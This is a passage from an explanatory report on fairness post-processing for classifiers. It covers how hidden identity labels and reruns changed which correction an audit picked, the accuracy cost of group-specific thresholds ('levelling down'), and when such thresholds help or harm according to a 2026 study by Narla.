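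Hiding labels changed the choice in 37.3% of comparisons, while repeating the audit with complete labels and a different random seed changed it in 53.8%. The reruns also drew different rows of data, so the 53.8% reflects more than randomness in the methods. The study therefore supports only the conclusion that hiding labels mattered less than rerunning the whole audit. With no labels at all, the choice changed in 60.2% of comparisons, but two of the methods then produce exactly the uncorrected model. Counting identical models as one reduces the figure to 43.7%.

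One option sets a separate threshold for each group, following Hardt and colleagues. It reduced the equalized odds gap between combinations of race and sex by 8.7 points, but it also lowered accuracy by 13.3 points, both overall and in the worst-off combination. Tomar calls this "levelling down" because the method makes groups more equal by making the model worse for everyone. The linear program had a similar effect on the invented comments when it raised the false positive rate for other topics to nearly 15%.

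Plain accuracy somewhat exaggerates the loss, because this option, unlike the others, is meant to achieve high balanced accuracy. Balanced accuracy fell by 5.7 points overall and by 3.2 points in the worst-off combination.

Tomar kept complete labels for evaluation, so the study does not test the group-to-overall estimate. A site with incomplete identity labels could also measure the gaps wrongly and therefore choose a poor correction. The data describe people with a recorded race and sex, not texts that may mention several identities.

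Whether a correction is worthwhile depends partly on the size of the original gap. Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, applied group-specific thresholds to data on lending, health care, criminal justice and other fields. The thresholds reduced the difference between groups in the rate of positive decisions in 9 of 14 cases where it had been above 0.2, but increased it in 3 of 4 cases where it had been below 0.05. In the other five large-gap cases, the thresholds also reduced the difference when Narla either excluded very small groups or fitted the thresholds on separate data. For a toxicity classifier, both precautions require more labelled comments from each group.
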